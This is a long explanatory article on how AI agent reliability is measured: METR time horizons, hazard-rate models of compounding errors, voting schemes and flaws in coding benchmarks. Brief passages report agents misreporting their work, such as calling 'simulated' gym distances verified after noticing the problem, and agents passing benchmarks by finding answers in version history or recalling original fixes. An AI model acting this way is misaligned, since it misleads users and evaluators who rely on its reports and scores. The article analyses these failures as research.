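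Another problem is that METR's curve has only two parameters. METR can't fit the top of the curve separately from the middle, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

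Small changes to the formula also affect the 99% horizon proportionally far more than the 80% horizon. In one variant, Barry multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, assuming that a model will occasionally fail even a trivial task. If h and β stay at 12 hours and 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon from 71 minutes to 68 and the 99% horizon from 20 seconds to about 6 seconds.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. That may well be right, but a growth rate doesn't show how long those horizons are. Kwa writes that some jobs aren't worth automating below a success rate of about 98%, particularly where errors are costly and hard to spot. For those jobs, a buyer can learn almost nothing from the time horizon.

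### How far the figure depends on the tasks

METR reports a wide margin of error with each horizon. Analysts calculate it by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks within those families and runs, and refitting the curve each time. In his March analysis, Barry called the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty and said it often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. The range is wider for the strongest models because they pass most of the available tasks, which leaves only a few long ones to show where their success falls off. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

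A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5 to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He attributed the drop to the small number of tasks.

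Other choices have smaller but not trivial effects. Barry tried other curves, including one that assumes failure can happen at any point in the work, a risk that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) studies with METR's published runs. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the task lengths could also inflate the longest horizons. About 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. Barry's rough correction cut the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

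Changing the domain has a much larger effect than any of these. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine other benchmarks with METR's own software tasks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and programs much as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the software horizon is 100 minutes, that means 1 to 2.5 minutes. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. The comparison is noisy because several benchmarks had only overall scores, so METR had to assume the slope of the curve for them, but a wrong slope is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

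In some domains, task length hardly predicts success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to a job's price, which should reflect how much work the job takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which has little to do with how hard the questions are. METR advises reporting the plain success rate in such cases.

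Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also found that their scores drop substantially when they are judged on the overall quality of their work, such as when people review code that has passed its tests.

### Equal ratios, unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task is for AI based on which models solved it. At the same time, they fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time, requiring only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

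Average difficulty for the models rose steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The two statisticians tested their curve on data it had not been fitted to by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Their predictions beat the best of METR's own methods on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the re-analysis changes the estimates for earlier models more than those for the latest ones.

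Nguyen and Fithian also found that they could reproduce METR's published horizons almost perfectly by rescaling a general ability score for each model that makes no reference to human time. Their own horizons, which allow for the flat stretch, match the published ones less well. METR's chart may therefore be a good ranking of models by ability but a less reliable guide to the hours on its axis. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that tasks longer than a day could include another flat stretch, or a steep one, which METR's standard formula would not reveal.

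### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published a new version of the chart, which added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

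The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If they are as noisy as the expert estimates in the older set, many could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Any figure more precise than "about a week" is probably unjustified.

The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a program can check the answers, but no program can check whether a research idea is good. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so this weakness could not have shown up in the earlier time horizons.

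OpenAI's records of its own research point the same way. They appeared in *Research acceleration* (2026), two days before METR's update. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6, METR's formula would predict an 83% success rate on a three-hour task. The two sets of tasks differ too much for this comparison to test the formula, but if OpenAI had relied on the 83% to plan its research, it would have greatly overestimated its agents' success.

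### The slope and the level

Kwa defends the time horizon by saying that METR never set out to measure any one model precisely. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. He considers the rate of improvement and the date when agents will reach a one-month horizon the most important numbers.

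The arithmetic supports him. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, correcting the error would lower the whole line but leave the doubling time unchanged. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a forecast of when agents will reach a given task length would be off by only about a year.

An independent check backs this up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks with few timings and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were far less stable. Allowing for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. For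 the agent with a 12-hour horizon, an error of that size would put its success rate on eight-hour tasks anywhere between 44% and 68%. Such an error hardly affects a forecast for the next decade, but it could change whether a firm gives the agent eight-hour jobs.

Some errors do change the slope. If stronger people tend to attempt the harder tasks, those tasks will look shorter than they are, and the bias will grow with the horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longest tasks have no human timings, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

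The slope has also changed over time. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019, and its latest estimate is about half as long. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four models of the trend fit past results equally well but give very different forecasts. A doubling time that accurately describes several years of results can therefore be a poor basis for predicting the next several.

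It is less clear whether the same growth rate holds for other work. In METR's 2025 comparison, visual computer use was improving about as fast as software, from a much lower level, but the time horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system was doubling only about every 20 months. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving at real research work far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. Naam puts METR-style horizons at 80% success at 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's, and says that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

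The gap in level is within the range that METR found between domains. Naam's point about growth is a more serious challenge because it concerns the part of the chart that METR defends. But it relies on four months of data from one company. Naam also compares that data with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than with horizons that METR measured. A fairer test would track the same models on METR's tasks and on a company's own work for a year or more.

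## Does an agent have a half-life? How errors add up over many steps

METR's curves show how far an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but they don't explain why. The usual explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting N steps right in a row is 0.99^N. That chance is 90% for 10 steps, just under 50% for 69, and 37% for 100. If the error rate is cut to 0.1% per step, the chance doesn't drop below 50% until 693 steps.

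The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky. If 68 steps of a 69-step run never fail and the other fails 69% of the time, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but the agent completes only 31% of its runs. The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its errors would complete 71% of its runs. Finally, it assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't change the chance of one at step 11.

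Finally, every step has to be necessary, but an agent's log usually includes searches that led nowhere and did no harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A long run may therefore be a result of errors as well as a cause of them.

A steep drop on long tasks doesn't show whether these assumptions hold. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and concluded that failure compounds non-linearly with task length. But a constant, independent 1% chance of error at each step would also produce a non-linear decline, because the chance of completing N steps without an error would be 0.99^N.

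### Ord's constant hazard

Few real tasks come with an agreed number of steps, but METR had measured how long its tasks take a person. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used that time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human working time, given no failure so far, is always the same. Success then decays like a radioactive sample, and the agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, h:

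success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. His curve fitted the results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two.

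The people METR timed did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve might combine people with different half-lives. He added in a footnote that the same caution applies to agents, because if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average success rate over all tasks will decay more slowly than a single half-life predicts.

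### Hamilton's fit and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard curve in the study of survival times. It adds one parameter, the shape k:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. When k is 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model.

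These results changed Ord's mind. In February, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. He noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, so the improved fit was not enough evidence on its own. He was convinced because every model's shape was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. Most were around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

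For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two curves give these horizons:

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 28 hours | 49 hours |

A falling hazard therefore makes high reliability harder to achieve. If the median is fixed, a lower risk of failure late in a task means a higher risk at the start, so the agent fails more often on short tasks than it would with a constant hazard.

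Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, although the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. METR's formula gave 20 seconds for a 12-hour agent because it used the slope for Claude Opus 4.6, and a slope of 0.6 in that formula makes a flatter curve than a shape of 0.6 in the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

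### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Hamilton's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones. METR scores a run only at the end, so its data do not show when in a run the agent failed. We therefore can't conclude from the curve that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, for instance by coming to understand the task.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls to 50% at about 3 hours, so the last column shows an agent with a 3-hour half-life on every task for comparison.

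| Task length | 1-hour half-life | 16-hour half-life | Average | Single 3-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 79% |
| 3 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 2% | 77% | 39% | 25% |
| 12 hours | 0.02% | 59% | 30% | 6% |

The average success rate is lower than a single half-life predicts on short tasks and higher on long ones, which is the pattern that convinced Ord. The average falls quickly at first because the agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, then slowly because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The averages at 1 hour and 12 hours correspond to a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.54, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

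In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao proves that mixtures of constant hazards can reproduce any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, and any of METR's logistic curves with a slope of 1 or less. Mixtures of rising hazards can reproduce them too. The shapes below 1 are therefore compatible with agents whose risk of failure falls, rises or stays constant as they work.

The difference matters when a firm is deciding whether to split a long job into several fresh runs. If the hazard really falls during a run, every restart brings back the risky early period. If it is constant, splitting the job makes no difference unless someone checks the work between runs. If it rises, fresh starts help.

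### Running the same task twice

Repeating runs is one way to test the explanations, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. With a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task (pass^2) equals the chance of succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. In the example above, both are 58%. If the hazard fell during each run, pass^2 would instead match the success rate on tasks more than twice as long, or less than twice as long if the hazard rose.

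Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no statistically clear sign of a falling hazard in any version of the main analysis. In the newer of METR's two data sets, the typical model's pass^2 matched its success rate on tasks about 1.6 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. The rise was statistically clear for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people.

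The test also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, but Zhao's own experiments show that this can be false. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic, at each step multiplying the previous result by a number from one list and adding a number from another. It did 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 steps and 48, with the first 24 steps identical. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

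OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop, of about 31 percentage points, when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. The biggest cause in both models seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though for Qwen they added only 144 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). An agent can therefore do worse on long tasks because length makes every step harder, without its hazard changing as it works. Scores taken at the end of a task usually aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Zhao suggests using tasks that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

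Zhao also gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Qwen's error rate returned to about its level on the shorter task. Dividing the work helped here, but someone had to supply a correct intermediate result.

### Do correlated errors make success rarer?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou argue that an agent's errors are positively correlated because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They infer that success must fall faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and in their appendix they use this to derive an upper limit on the success rate. The correlation is plausible, but it doesn't imply that success falls faster.

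Take two steps that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed in 81% of runs. If the failures always occur together, both steps succeed in 90%. For two steps that each have an error rate of ε:

chance that both succeed = (1 − ε)² + covariance of the two failures

Positive correlation makes the covariance positive, which raises the chance of a clean run. When the failures always coincide, the true chance is 90%, which exceeds the appendix's upper limit of 75%.

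Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But if the average number of errors stays the same, concentrating them in some runs leaves more runs with none. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, 37% of runs have no errors. If half of the runs instead have a 2% error rate and the other half have no errors, the average is the same, but 57% of runs have no errors. It is possible to construct exceptions with three or more steps, but when a shared cause, such as task difficulty, makes all the steps riskier in some runs than in others, more runs have no errors than if errors were independent at the same average rate.

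An early error can still make later errors more likely. Suppose the first of two steps fails 10% of the time, and the second fails 10% of the time after a success but 50% of the time after a failure. The share of runs without errors is still 81%, because the extra risk affects only runs that have already gone wrong. But the chance of two failures rises from 1% to 5%, so if the task can tolerate one mistake, the agent's success rate falls from 99% to 95%. This kind of dependence therefore lowers success rates on tasks where the agent could have recovered from an error.

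### What the experiments in "Beyond pass@1" found

The experiments are more useful than the theory. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks into four bands by how long a person would need. With the simpler of two scaffolds, average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes. It was 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 52% on longer ones.

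They gave two examples to show that this decline was faster than independence predicts. They raised Qwen3 30B's success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power, which predicts 33% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, but the model scored 22%. For Mistral Nemo they squared the rate, which predicts 29% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, but the model scored 12%. However, when the fourth-power calculation is applied to all ten models, eight score higher than it predicts, some by a wide margin. Mistral 24B, for example, scored 63% when the prediction was 30%.

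The fourth power is also too lenient a test of a constant hazard per human minute. The longer tasks took at least six times as long as the short ones, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate no higher than the short-task rate raised to the sixth power. All ten models did better than that, as one would expect from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

They also found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They read this as a sign of correlated errors. It could equally mean that the longest tasks begin with harder subtasks, or that a longer prompt makes the same subtask harder, as in Zhao's experiments.

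Scores fell much more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. Khanal and colleagues gave agents partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One likely reason is that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. If each tool call carries a risk of failure, an agent's half-life, measured by how long tasks take a person, will differ between kinds of work.

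### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* provides the most direct evidence that a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper's researchers gave the model the plan and knowledge it needed, then planted wrong answers in the record of its earlier steps. Its accuracy on later steps fell. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the difficulty of the task can't explain the drop.

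A later paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), notes that larger models were no less prone to this effect, but that it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports that the model performed better when it saw only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its own mistakes. This works only if the task doesn't depend on older information. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

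Evidence from ordinary runs is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite an example in which GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult code would produce the same pattern even if a failed edit didn't make the next one more likely to fail.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Counting faulty steps would miss most of the damage, which came from one false belief that the agent never checked.

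To see how common this is, they analysed 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which teams of agents mostly answered questions or wrote code. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, and invented facts or results for 26%.

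In 68 runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

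Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how often human annotators would agree with it, but they did compare its choices with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases. Some difference is expected, because a decisive mistake can come later than the fault that led to it.

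The sample also contains only failures. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects its mistake, the run may succeed and be left out of the sample, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. The early median doesn't show that the hazard falls during a run. On tasks of a fixed length, an agent with a constant hazard that completes only one run in 40 would also have a median first fault about 18% of the way through its failed runs.

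### Error, repair and failure

Wang and colleagues model recovery with three states: clean, contaminated and permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a chance q of picking up an error and becoming contaminated. A contaminated run has a chance r of being repaired and becoming clean again, and a chance b of failing permanently. In their illustration, q is 3% and b is 5%. The table also includes a case with half as many errors.

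| | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 11% | 5% |
| No repair, half as many new errors | 31% | 22% |
| 10% chance of repair per step | 44% | 36% |
| 25% chance of repair per step | 64% | 58% |

With these numbers, even a modest ability to repair errors helps more than halving the number of errors. In this model, an agent that recovers from errors can still have something close to a half-life. With a 25% chance of repair, the hazard soon settles at just under 0.5% per step, which gives a half-life of about 150 steps. Without repair, it eventually settles at 3%, which gives a half-life of 23 steps.

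These numbers are invented, and real errors may be harder to repair than a single parameter suggests. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, an instruction or a rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it after being restored. An independent judge reading the unused evidence would have reached 74% of the faults, but Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with such a judge to test whether it would prevent the failures.

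### A million steps without an error

Repairing errors at every step can keep them from multiplying. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model that does no extended reasoning, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the model made every move correctly.

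It did not do this as one agent in one long run. Each call to the model covered a single move, and the prompt contained only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model never had to devise a plan or remember what it had done. For each move, the system collected several answers and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, then:

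chance that the vote is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^3)

If p is 99.9%, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion times, and the chance of completing all the moves correctly is about 99.9%. With one answer per move, that chance would be practically zero. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

The calculation relies on errors being independent between attempts at the same move. If the model makes the same mistake every time, voting will select the wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and tended to recur on the same moves. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

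Few office tasks meet these conditions. The puzzle has a known solution, so the researchers could measure the error rate in advance, and they could describe its relevant state in a line or two. Each move is also simple enough for the model to get right nearly every time, and identical answers are easy to count. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the execution of a given plan, and that it is unclear which important problems can be divided up like this. An agent that handles refunds could use voting to decide whether a purchase falls within the return period. But if it has misunderstood what the customer wants, and every call starts from that misunderstanding, more votes won't correct the mistake.

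## From benchmark to working codebase: coding agents under changed conditions

The vote in the Towers of Hanoi experiment worked partly because the researchers could measure the model's error rate on the same kind of move it would later make a million times. A company that buys a coding agent rarely has that advantage. It knows how the agent scored on public code, but it wants to know how often the agent will fail on the company's own code.

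Three things can change between a benchmark and a working codebase. The tasks may include more large features and fewer small bug fixes. The working conditions may differ because the code is private, the requests are vague or the agent works on a live system. The standard of success may also be stricter, since the people who maintain the code want more from it than passing tests. Most studies change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a drop in the score.

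### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became the standard test of coding agents. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. Someone had already resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code.

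OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark scores an agent. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests on the agent's finished code, none of which the agent has seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass unless the agent has broken something. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

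The developers wrote many of these tests to check one specific fix, so another fix that works just as well can fail them. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless it uses that name. In another, the tests check for three bugs, but the issue describes only one.

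Those flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left for real improvement.

Contamination, the presence of answers in a model's training data, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The tests for one of them required a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

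### Harder problems, private code and vaguer requests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) aimed for harder problems whose solutions were less likely to have appeared in training data. Almost a third of the problems in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines, while the average solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files. Pro also includes languages other than Python. The researchers drew the public problems from projects whose licences might deter companies from training on the code, and the private ones from code they bought from startups.

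GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but in September 2025 they scored only about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Harder tasks explain only part of the drop. Those runs also had a spending limit of $2 each, and GPT-5 did far better in the main results of the SWE-bench Pro paper, where Deng and colleagues mention no such limit.

| Model | Public code, $2 limit | Public code, main results | Private code |
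|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | – | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | – | 10.1% |

If the spending limit explains the difference between the first two columns, it accounts for about a third of GPT-5's drop from SWE-bench Verified. The limit also affects how much worse the models seem to be on private code, but Deng and colleagues don't state what it was for those runs. Moving to private code lowered GPT-5's score by about 10 points if the limit was $2, and by 26 if there was none.

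Even the smaller gap doesn't isolate the effect of private code. The 276 private problems may be harder than the public ones. The models are also less likely to have been trained on solutions to the private problems, so some of the gap could come from contamination raising the public scores.

Another experiment in the paper kept the same problems, code and tests but changed the request. Each problem in Pro normally comes with a list of requirements and, where needed, the function names used in the tests. When Deng and colleagues removed these and left only the problem description, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. These drops may overstate how much worse agents would do on a firm's two-sentence requests, because the change also affected the grading. Without the list, an agent has to choose its own names, and working solutions fail the tests if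 their names don't match. Someone would have to read the failed solutions to find out how many were really wrong.

All of these scores are now out of date. The best score on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software engineers who reviewed the suspicious problems judged 249 of the 731 public problems to be broken.

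That leaves 482 sound problems, but a score of 80.3% means passing 587, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For roughly 69 of the broken problems, the engineers mainly complained that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. At least 36 passes therefore came on problems with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Some of those passes could be good guesses, and others could come from remembering the original fix or looking it up. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new scientific model, mentions a change to Pro's test environment that stopped agents from finding answers in the code's version history.

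In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every published score to come with an audit trail. This would list the faults reviewers found, the hidden requirements in the tests and the checks for leaked answers, and give a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be particularly useful here, because the 80.3% covers both sound and broken problems in unknown proportions.

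### Scores in late 2026

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a newer benchmark, contains 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and its reference solution changes 471 lines. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. The grader gives partial credit, so these scores are average marks, not the share of tasks solved. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs.

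Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing models, but the scores are a poor forecast of success on ordinary work, because tasks chosen this way produce low scores however well the models do elsewhere.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), from September, uses private code from companies with real customers. One task asks the agent to fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. The agent has to work out which businesses set their own rates, which customers are exempt and when to consult an outside tax service. Four models took both tests:

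| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE, average marks | Real-SWE, share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32–34% | 23.8% |

The code, tasks, scaffolds and scoring all differ between the columns, so the gaps don't measure the effect of private code. The change in ranking among the top agents could also be chance, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks, with eight runs of each. If an agent tends to pass or fail the same tasks on every run, the 95% margin on a score near 35% is about 30 points either way. A buyer can conclude from these scores that the best agents still fail often on some company code, but not how often they would fail on another company's.

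### Would a maintainer merge it?

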